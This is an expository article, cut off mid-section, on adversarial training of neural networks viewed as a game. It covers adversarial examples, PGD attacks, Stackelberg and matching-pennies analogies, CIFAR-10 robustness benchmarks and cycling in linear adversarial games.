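# Adversarial games for training neural networks: robustness to attack and coordination between agents

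## Training as a game: the players, the payoffs and what counts as a gain

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. In ordinary training, an algorithm feeds the network examples from a fixed collection, measures its mistakes with a single number, called the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. In adversarial training, a second process, called the attacker, searches for inputs that the current version of the network gets wrong, and the network then trains on those inputs. Once the network has changed, the attacker has to search again.

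In related work, researchers train several networks together so that they learn to cooperate, sometimes with a disrupted or hostile member in the group. Researchers have applied one approach or the other to image classifiers, simulated robots, Go programs, language models and teams of agents in video games. They describe both approaches using terms from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others choose.

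### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The change was too small for a person to notice, but it changed the label assigned by GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories.

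A network can fail this way and still have an excellent test score, because the test score is an average over inputs chosen without regard to the network. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures it labels correctly, was 94.78%. Its robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly under a specified attack, was 0% when the attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range.

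Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with arithmetic. A unit that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results would receive 3,072 inputs from a CIFAR-10 picture (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). If every weight has a size of 0.05 and the attacker moves every input by 8/255, or about 0.031, in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by 0.031 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.8. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and typically shift the sum by less than 0.1. The attacker's limit applies to each input separately, so the total effect grows with the number of inputs while the picture looks the same.

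Researchers dispute whether this account fits real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, the opposite of the assumption behind the arithmetic. Salvatore and colleagues prefer a geometric explanation. They sampled the images that an ordinary network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence and found that these spread across about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for natural photographs of the same class. A region that large passes close to almost any picture. Across 18 networks, larger regions were associated with lower robust accuracy, but this is only a correlation, and the causal argument rests on a toy model. Adversarial training can work whichever explanation is right, because it needs only an attacker that finds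 such inputs with little computation.

### Matching pennies

In game theory, a game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. When the players are neural networks, each network's parameters are its strategy and its training score is its payoff.

In matching pennies, two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal it. Even wins a penny if the coins match and Odd wins one if they differ. Each cell below gives Even's payoff and then Odd's.

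| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Even: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. This is called a zero-sum game. In a non-zero-sum game, the players' objectives differ but are not exact opposites.

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given, fixed strategy of the other player. If both coins start on heads and the players take turns best-responding, Odd first switches to tails, because Odd wins when the coins differ. Even then switches to tails to match. Odd goes back to heads, Even follows, and both coins are on heads again. Each switch improved the payoff of the player who made it, but after four switches both players have the same payoffs as at the start.

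A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. No cell of the table is an equilibrium, because in each one a player would gain by switching. An equilibrium exists if the players can choose at random, which is called playing a mixed strategy. If Even shows heads with probability *p*, Odd's expected payoff is 1 − 2*p* from heads and 2*p* − 1 from tails. These are equal only at *p* = 1/2, and at any other value Odd does better by always showing the side with the higher payoff. The same reasoning applies to Odd's choice, so in equilibrium both players show heads with probability 1/2 and each has an expected payoff of zero.

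Networks can fall into the same loop. Ge and Zhu (2024), in *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems*, describe adversarial training as alternating best responses and warn that it may cycle indefinitely when the game is not convex-concave. A game is convex-concave when its payoff is bowl-shaped for the player who minimises it and dome-shaped for the player who maximises it, and games between deep networks generally don't have that shape. Repeated improvements in a training log are therefore weak evidence that the final network is better than an early one.

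### The game against an attacker

The standard formula for adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, *x* for an input, *y* for its correct label and *L* for the loss. The attacker adds an alteration δ, chosen from an allowed set *S*, to the input. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed alteration that raises the loss most for each input, usually by projected gradient descent, a series of small steps that each increase the loss. 𝔼 denotes the average of these worst-case losses over all inputs, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to lower it. Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker can choose a different alteration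 for each input.

If the worst-case loss on an input is low enough, no change in *S*, whether from a known attack or a new one, can fool the network on that input. This guarantee depends on *S*, which must be limited. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker allowed to change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover the label.

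As written, the game is zero-sum, because the attacker maximises the same loss that the classifier minimises. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue that this is a mistake in practice. Training algorithms replace the number of errors, which is what matters, with a smoother substitute that is easier to optimise, and they show that this substitution voids the guarantee. They instead give the attacker and the classifier separate objectives.

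The order of moves matters too. In matching pennies the players reveal their coins at the same moment. If Even had to show a coin first, Odd would win every round. A game in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, sees it before choosing is a Stackelberg game. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, compare the possible orders with a small table of losses. With their free constant set to one half, it reads:

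| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier 1** | 0 | −1/2 |
| **Classifier 2** | −1 | 0 |

A lower loss is better for the classifier. If the classifier commits first, the attacker can respond to either row with an attack that gives a loss of 0. If the attacker commits first, its better choice is attack 2, and the classifier can then reduce the loss to −1/2. If both choose at once, the equilibrium is mixed, with the classifier playing the top row two-thirds of the time and an average loss of −1/3. The loss is therefore highest when the classifier commits first and lowest when the attacker does. Gao and colleagues prove that this ranking holds for adversarial training on any finite set of examples, although some of the losses may be equal.

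Sources disagree about which player leads in adversarial training. Ge and Zhu treat the attacker as the leader, since it crafts an example before the model updates. That matches the order of steps in a training loop, but in the formula the attacker chooses δ after seeing θ, which makes the classifier the leader. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) sets up its security problems the same way, with a defender who commits and an attacker who observes. Treating the classifier as the leader is also the more cautious assumption for a product, since attackers can study a model once its developer releases it. Jin and Netrapalli (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that definitions of a solution borrowed from simultaneous games do not fit here, because swapping the minimum and the maximum generally changes the answer.

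Committing first has a theoretical advantage, because Gao and colleagues prove that, for networks of a fixed size and structure, the game always has an equilibrium when the classifier commits first. If both players move simultaneously, there may be no equilibrium without randomisation. The proof shows that a best network exists, but does not guarantee that training will find it.

### The game with a shared reward

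In a common-payoff game all players receive the same reward, so it is the usual model of a cooperating team. For example, two robots that meet in a corridor pass safely only if both keep to their left or both keep to their right. Each cell of the payoff table gives the reward that both robots receive.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

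Alternating best responses settle immediately in this game. If A keeps left, B's best response is to keep left, and then neither can gain by changing. But both keeping right is an equally good equilibrium, so the convention a pair reaches depends on chance factors in training, such as the random starting parameters.

The choice of training partner matters as much as the payoffs. In self-play, a model trains against, or together with, copies of itself. This takes few resources and keeps the players evenly matched, but the copies share habits and blind spots. In co-training, an attacker and a defender are separate models that adapt to each other as they train. The attacker in the formula of Mądry and colleagues is simpler than either, because it is a search procedure that learns nothing from one input to the next and attacks only the current network.

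A game is both cooperative and hostile when a team trains against an adversary that controls one of its members or that member's messages. The team members share a reward that the adversary tries to minimise, so the game is common-payoff within the team and zero-sum between the team and the adversary. Suppose one agent can see which of two doors is open and sends a message naming it to a second agent, the walker, which has to choose a door. Both agents score 1 if the walker picks the open door and 0 otherwise. The adversary can reverse the message. If the walker follows the messages, the adversary does best to reverse them. The walker then does best to take the opposite door, after which the adversary should leave the messages alone and the walker should go back to following them. This is matching pennies again, so at equilibrium the team averages one half, the same score the walker would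 get by guessing without a message.

The result changes if the adversary may reverse only one message in five, because a walker that believes every message then scores at least 4/5. Training against an adversary without limits would teach the team to ignore its own messages, so the limit matters here as much as *S* does for images. Some designs instead reward the adversary for the team's regret, the gap between the team's score and the best score it could have reached, so the adversary gains nothing by setting an impossible task.

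### Three comparisons

A network may do better after adversarial training because of the game itself, or because it was trained for longer or on more varied data, or because the test was easy. Showing that the game caused the improvement requires three comparisons.

The most basic comparison is with the same network without adversarial training, with both versions tested with and without an attack. For a classifier, this means reporting both clean and robust accuracy. For a language model, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the failure the attacker wants. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines 186 robust image classifiers and notes that papers rarely state what an ordinary model would have scored on unaltered images. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower than that of matched ordinary models, depending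 on the dataset and the attack. About half of those matches used a related architecture rather than the same one. With exact matches only, the range was 4 to 14 points.

A comparison with the same model trained on fixed attacks is harder to find. The experimenter would generate a fixed set of attacks and train a second copy of the model on them for just as long. If the first copy still did better, the difference would come from training against an attacker that kept adapting. Goodfellow and colleagues ran a related control on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples, and adversarial training cut this to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. The gain therefore required more than arbitrary changes to the pixels, but the control doesn't show how much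 of it depended on renewing the attacks as the network changed. Mądry and colleagues report that networks trained on attacks computed from other, similar networks still failed against attacks aimed directly at them. This at most suggests that renewing the attacks matters, because the training methods differed in other ways as well.

The remaining comparison tests the network against an attacker absent from training. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on a quick, single-step attack, and when the allowed changes were large the networks learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to one that takes many steps. They also criticise an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy against changes of up to 0.7 of the pixel range. An attacker with that allowance can turn every picture the same grey, and a classifier has to give the grey picture a single label, which is wrong for every class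 but one, so the 70% reflected a weak attack. More generally, as Salvatore and colleagues note, a measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true one, because an untried attack may be stronger. The most informative test is usually an adaptive attack, one designed or optimised against the particular defence.

To test how well cooperating agents work with an unfamiliar partner, experimenters use cross-play, which pairs agents that trained separately. In the corridor, a pair of robots that learned to keep left scores 1, as does a pair that learned to keep right, but a new pair made of one robot from each scores 0.

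## Image classifiers trained against an attacker that alters pixels

Image classifiers provide the clearest record of what adversarial training achieves, because research groups have used the same small images and the same limit on the attacker since 2017. The record starts with Mądry and colleagues, who defined the objectives of the attacker and the classifier in a formula and implemented it with a training algorithm.

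### The training loop

The algorithm needs a precise limit on the attacker. Colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture run from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each one by at most 8. The allowed set *S* therefore contains every alteration δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε, where ε = 8. This set is an ℓ∞ ball, and papers usually give its radius as 8/255.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, then searches the set. It starts from a random point near the original picture and repeats one update:

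$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here *x*ᵗ is the altered picture after *t* steps. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives the rate at which the loss rises as each colour value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and α sets the size of the step. The projection Π clips any value that has moved more than ε from the original. Suppose ε = 8, α = 2, and a colour value starts at 100. The random start moves it to 105, and the loss rises as the value increases, so the next step moves it to 107. The following step would move it to 109, but the projection clips it to 108.

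On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran seven steps of size 2 for each training picture. The algorithm then made an ordinary training update, using the altered picture in place of the original:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^{*}, y)$$

Here δ* is the alteration the attack found, and η is the size of the update. In practice, the update uses the average over a batch of pictures.

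The update treats δ* as fixed, although changing the network also changes the best attack. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, justifies this if the loss is smooth and δ* is the alteration that maximises it. Neither condition holds exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues support the method with their experiments, in which the loss on attacked training pictures fell steadily.

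Mądry and colleagues also checked whether projected gradient descent (PGD) was finding only weak attacks. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different alterations with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attacker relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. The conjecture does not cover attackers that have other information or use a different loss.

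Adversarial training takes more computing time than ordinary training because every attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation. In *PRBench*, a comparison of 229 trained networks, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured 30 seconds for one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set with PGD and 3 seconds without it. Some faster variants use the same gradient calculations for both the attack and the training update, which brings the computing time close to that of ordinary training.

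### A classifier with two inputs

A linear classifier is simple enough to attack and train by hand. It computes *w*·*x* + *b* and answers +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin, *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*), is positive when the answer is correct. As in the arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues, the attacker does best by moving every input by the full allowance ε in the direction that lowers the margin. Input *i* then costs the classifier ε|*w*ᵢ|, which gives

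$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} y\,\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big) \;=\; y\,(w\cdot x+b)\;-\;\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

With *w* = (2, −1), *x* = (0.3, 0.1), *b* = 0 and *y* = +1, the margin is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If ε = 0.1, the attacker moves the input to (0.2, 0.2) and the margin falls to 0.2, so the answer is still correct. If ε = 0.2, the attacker moves it to (0.1, 0.3) and the margin falls to −0.1, so the answer is wrong. The answer changes once ε passes 0.5/3, or about 0.167, where 3 is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

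Training this classifier against ε = 0.2 moves the weights in the direction of the attacked input, (0.1, 0.3), because that direction raises the worst-case margin fastest. Adding half of that input to the weights gives (2.05, −0.85) and a worst-case margin of −0.05. Two more such steps give (2.15, −0.55) and a worst-case margin of +0.05, so the attack now fails.

The same formula suggests why robustness might reduce accuracy on unaltered images. A weight *w*ᵢ adds at most |*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ| to the margin, while the attacker can subtract ε|*w*ᵢ|. An input with |*x*ᵢ| < ε therefore lowers the worst-case margin even if it favors the correct class. Adversarial training pushes the classifier to ignore such inputs, although they would help it classify unaltered images.

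For a linear classifier, one step of size ε finds the worst attack exactly. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction as the pixels change, so PGD takes many small steps.

### The first results

Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST's handwritten digits against an attacker that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range. The network still classified 89.3% of digits correctly under the strongest attack they tried. The same network with ordinary training classified only 6.4% correctly under a single-step attack.

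CIFAR-10 was harder. The adversarially trained network classified 56.1% of images correctly under a single-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design without adversarial training.

The size of the network also mattered. Small networks that could learn to classify MNIST digits with ordinary training failed when trained against PGD, and gave every picture the same label. Larger networks could learn to classify both the original digits and the altered ones. Mądry and colleagues explain this by the shape of the boundary between classes, which has to bend around the box of altered versions of each picture instead of a single point.

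### Defences that hid their gradients

PGD follows the gradient, so a defence can score well against it by shrinking the gradient without making the network any more reliable. Suppose the two-input classifier first rounds each input to the nearest 0.1. Tiny changes to the input now leave the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never leaves its starting point. The classifier would appear highly robust in the test, yet the input (0.1, 0.3) would still fool it.

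Some early defences looked robust for this reason. Defensive distillation, a method from 2015 and 2016, trained networks to give such confident outputs that their gradients almost vanished. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2016 that it gave little protection against an attack that accounted for the vanishing gradients.

Testing with a single attack can still be misleading, as a recent case shows. Zhang and colleagues tested CVaR, a method that samples random alterations of each picture and trains mainly on the most damaging ones. The network's robust accuracy was 41.79% under ten-step PGD and 33.45% under 20 steps, but 0% when the attack used a loss from Carlini and Wagner. That loss compares the score of the correct label with that of the highest-scoring wrong label, a gap that the attacker in BETA, the algorithm of Robey and colleagues, also uses. Whatever the exact cause, PGD's search had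 been poorly guided toward the network's errors.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, reduces this risk by running four different attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. Some follow gradients and the rest use only the network's outputs, so flattening the gradient does not stop all of them. The network counts as robust on a picture only if every attack fails.

*RobustBench* (2021) introduced a public leaderboard that scores networks with AutoAttack. It restricts which kinds of network researchers can submit, to exclude defences that merely block gradients. It also invites outside researchers to send in adaptive attacks, because developers could otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack.

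The attack used for testing affects comparisons with older results. Zhang and colleagues trained a medium-sized network with PGD and measured 49.46% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack but 46.34% under AutoAttack. The 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 would probably also be a few points lower under AutoAttack.

### From 45.8% to about 75%

By 2019, researchers had added unlabelled photographs to the training data, and one network trained this way has a robust accuracy of 59.53% on the leaderboard. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% by adding millions of images from a diffusion model, a network that generates new images resembling its training set. Peng and colleagues changed the structure of the classifier and raised the record to 71.07%.

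Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024 with a larger network and 500 million training samples, most of them generated pictures. The top network in Bunzel's catalogue, by Amini and colleagues, reaches 75.28% and has the same structure as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network. Its method, MeanSparse, adjusts a network after training, so a better attacker during training does not explain its lead.

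Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate. In 2025 they reported 74.97% and called it a record, but they had compared it only with results up to the 71.07% of 2023. Bunzel's survey of July 2026 found no leaderboard entry newer than 2024, so 75.28% remains the highest of these results.

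| Work | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 20-step PGD |
| Peng and colleagues | 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | AutoAttack |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack |
| Amini and colleagues | 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% | AutoAttack |
| Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% | AutoAttack |

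Much of this rise came from data. Wu and colleagues trained one transformer design against the same kind of attack, changing only the mixture of real and generated pictures. Training on the CIFAR-10 training set alone gave 56.85% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD and 77.16% clean accuracy. With 90% generated pictures, robust accuracy rose to 73.77% and clean accuracy to 94.40%. Transformers need more data than convolutional networks, so other designs may benefit less.

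Generated pictures reduce robust overfitting, in which a network resists attacks on its training pictures much better than attacks on new ones, but they do not replace the attacker. In Zhang and colleagues' tests without generated pictures, both ordinary training and training on uniform random noise gave a robust accuracy of 0% under AutoAttack, compared with 46.34% for PGD training. The search for damaging alterations was therefore necessary for any robustness, and additional data then made it much more effective.

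### How far more data and larger networks could go

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict where this progress would end. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the results. For generated pictures of perfect quality, it reads

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

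Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training pictures and *L* is the loss on test pictures, which combines performance with and without an attack. The constants *A*, *B*, α, β and *E* come from the fit, and α here is not the PGD step size. Larger networks shrink the first term and more training pictures shrink the second. The last term, *E*, remains however large the network and training set become.

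The formula was useful at sizes close to those in the experiments. It implied that Wang and colleagues had used too large a network and too little data for their 2023 record. With about the same amount of training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reduced the network from 267 million parameters to 79 million, and the score rose from 70.69% to 71.59%.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will eventually level off near 90%. They estimate that human-level performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Their largest training run used somewhat more than 10²¹, so the 90% limit is an extrapolation across eight or nine powers of ten. It also assumes that training methods stay the same.

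### Whether people can still recognise the pictures

A limit below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, or that some attacked pictures have no right answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, classified them.

The three people classified about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly, on average 25% lower than for the same pictures before the attack. GPT-4 classified 44.12% correctly. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters named the original class, or if one person named it with high confidence. This left 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the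 network. The other invalid pictures showed nothing clear.

If people correctly classified all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the limit from the formula. The agreement is suggestive, but the study is small and its raters knew the project. The attack also targeted the network, not people, so 90.46% does not measure how well people would withstand an attack designed to fool them.

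Mądry and colleagues assume in their formula that no alteration in *S* changes the correct label. At 8/255 on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, this is false for the invalid pictures, and the test marks a classifier wrong for answering as a person would. Removing these pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The researchers looked for invalid pictures only among the network's errors, so removing them could only raise its score. Even so, people averaged 96.46% on the remaining pictures by the same method of counting, so most of the gap between the network and people is real.

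### The cost on unaltered pictures

The average loss of clean accuracy in Bunzel's comparison with matched ordinary networks varies widely between tests:

| Test | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Loss of clean accuracy, all matches | Loss, same structure only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points | 7.92 points (41 networks) |
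| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points | 4.04 points (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points | 13.96 points (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points | 8.52 points (30 networks) |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small pictures, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs. The ℓ₂ test limits the combined size of the changes to a picture rather than the change to each colour value. Bunzel considers it a weaker threat at this setting.

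The 94 matches that use a related architecture as a proxy call for cautious interpretation. For WideResNet-70-16, a design that many robust networks use, the proxy is the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has a clean accuracy of 95.34% on CIFAR-10. If a WideResNet-70-16 trained without attacks would score higher, the proxy understates how much clean accuracy is lost through adversarial training.

On CIFAR-100, comparisons with proxy networks seem to overstate the loss of clean accuracy in robust networks. The leading robust network there has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies the proxy scored 95.34%, exactly what WideResNet-40-8 scores on CIFAR-10. WideResNet-28-10, a closely related ordinary network, scores only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The proxy score appears to come from the wrong dataset, so the average gap of 13.96 points between robust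 and ordinary networks of the same structure is the safer estimate.

Averages over several years also hide recent progress. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues' transformer has a clean accuracy of 95.76%, close to the 96.0% of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10. But their network had far more data and training, and an ordinary network given the same might also do better. The best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5%.

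### Changes outside the trained limit

Mądry and colleagues tested their networks against attacks of different sizes. The networks did at least as well against weaker attacks as against the one used in training, but accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply when attacks went just above the training limit. The MNIST network kept much of its accuracy under ℓ₂ attacks, although it had never trained on them.

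Random noise is an easier test than a deliberate attack, and adversarially trained networks can withstand much larger changes when they are random. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the pictures that each network classified correctly and measured how often the network still gave the right answer. PGD training used changes of about 0.03 of the colour range. Under noise four times that size, the PGD-trained network remained correct 94.85% of the time, compared with 47.07% for an ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training provides robustness to noise "for free".

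Their measure leaves out pictures that a network gets wrong before any noise is added, and the PGD network gets more of those wrong. Multiplying the two rates gives an approximate share of all test pictures that each network classifies correctly under noise:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive uniform noise of 0.12 | Approximate share correct under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
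| Ordinary | 94.85% | 47.07% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 70.48% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.32% | 85.32% | 79.6% |
| PGD attack | 83.83% | 94.85% | 79.5% |

Training with Gaussian noise protects a network against random noise as well as PGD training does, leaves it almost ten percentage points more accurate on clean images, and takes far less computation. At a noise level of 0.03, the ordinary network classifies about 93% of images correctly and the PGD network about 84%. Someone concerned only with random disturbances, such as grain in camera images, therefore has little reason to train against an attacker.

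### Agreement with human categories

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether resistance to small changes is a sign that a network sorts pictures more as people do. They used four robust ImageNet classifiers. For each pair, they used an image generator to search for pictures that the two confidently put in different categories, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two categories, with ten judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

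The four classifiers each agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to have it disagree with another classifier, which is no better than guessing. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The design explains part of this result. Two classifiers gave opposite answers to every picture and people had to pick one, so each choice agreed with exactly one classifier and the average over the four had to be 50%. A single classifier could still have agreed with people well over half the time if others agreed less often, but none did.

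Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues did not run ordinary classifiers on these pictures, so the experiment cannot show whether adversarial training brought the networks closer to human judgement. In earlier work that they cite, which used smaller pictures, people tended to side with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one, which suggests that adversarial training does have this effect.

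Reznik and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the fact that adversarial training constrains the network's answers only within a small distance of its training pictures, leaving the boundaries between categories largely unconstrained elsewhere. Among the 17 classifiers, they found no reliable link between higher robust accuracy and closer agreement with people.

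## Classifier games that cycle, and a version with two different objectives

Alternating best responses cycle in matching pennies, and Ge and Zhu warned that adversarial training could do the same. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that it does in one simple game, even though that game has a stable solution. Robey and colleagues instead criticise the attacker's objective, showing that an attacker can maximise the usual loss perfectly and still miss an alteration that would have caused an error.

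### A linear game that does not settle

The symmetric linear game uses a linear classifier like the one in the two-input example, but with any number of inputs and no constant *b*. Input *i* has an average value of μᵢ in class +1 and −μᵢ in class −1, and the inputs vary independently of one another within each class. The attacker may shift every input by up to ε. The two players compete over a single number:

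$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\delta}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the hinge loss, which is zero when the margin is at least 1 and rises linearly as the margin falls below 1. The second term penalises large weights, with a strength set by λ.

An input is robust if |μᵢ| is greater than ε, and non-robust otherwise. The attacker can push the average of a non-robust input past zero, so that a value that used to indicate one class now indicates the other. Suppose μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, and the classifier starts with a positive weight on this input. The attacker lowers the input for class +1 and raises it for class −1. The classifier then retrains fully on the altered data, and the attacker replies to the new weight:

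| Round | Weight before the attack | Average in class +1 after the attack | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | −0.01 | negative |
| 2 | negative | +0.03 | positive |
| 3 | positive | −0.01 | negative |

Balcan and colleagues prove that if the weight on a non-robust input is positive in one round, it is zero or negative in the next, and vice versa. The classifier could still settle if these weights shrank to zero. To rule this out, they consider data with one robust input, which matches the label with a fixed probability, and many weak inputs. The weights keep oscillating if there are enough weak inputs, the penalty λ is large enough, and ε is more than twice the average of each weak input.

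The game nevertheless has a Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises. The attacker shifts each robust input by the full ε but shifts each non-robust input only far enough to bring its average to zero. The non-robust inputs then carry no information about the class on average, so the classifier gives them zero weight, and the attacker would gain nothing by shifting them differently. Every equilibrium of the game has this classifier. Adversarial training misses it because the attacker shifts the non-robust inputs too far. A shift of 0.02 leaves such an input as informative as before, with its sign reversed.

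### How many updates to make against each attack

To avoid the cycle, Balcan and colleagues use the formula for the worst-case margin from the two-input example. They put the attacker's best reply directly into the loss, which becomes max(0, 1 − *y* *w*·*x* + εΣ|*w*ᵢ|), instead of computing an attack and then retraining against it. The term ε|*w*ᵢ| now changes with the weight, so reversing a sign gives no advantage. They call this optimal adversarial training and prove that it gives every non-robust input a weight of zero.

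They compared the two methods on artificial data with one robust input, correct 70% of the time, and 2,000 weak inputs with an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Together the weak inputs predict the class very well, because their sum in class +1 averages 20 and typically varies by only about 0.45. But an attacker with ε = 0.02 can subtract 40 from that sum. Ordinary adversarial training produced a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Optimal adversarial training scored 70% on both, as expected from a classifier that relies on the robust input.

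The difference also appeared when a linear classifier had to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with an attacker that could change each pixel by 64/255. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 80% with optimal adversarial training and about 20% with the ordinary method. Both methods updated the weights five times in each round. When Balcan and colleagues reduced this to one update, the two methods scored about the same. Compared with one update, the ordinary method scored about 10 percentage points lower with two and almost 20 points lower with three.

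In a linear classifier, one update against a fresh attack follows the slope of the worst-case loss, as optimal adversarial training does. The cycle comes from continuing to train against an attack after changes in the classifier have made it outdated. Mądry and colleagues' algorithm makes one update per attack, so the proof does not show that adversarial training cycles in the form researchers usually run. The proof does give a good reason not to train a network to completion on one batch of attacks before computing the next. There is no formula for the worst attack on a deep network, so the remedy does not carry over directly.

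### A loss that can rise without an error

The classification error for each picture is either 0 or 1. A tiny change to a pixel or a parameter almost never alters it, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and neither player can use it to improve. Both players therefore replace the error with a smooth loss, called a surrogate. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

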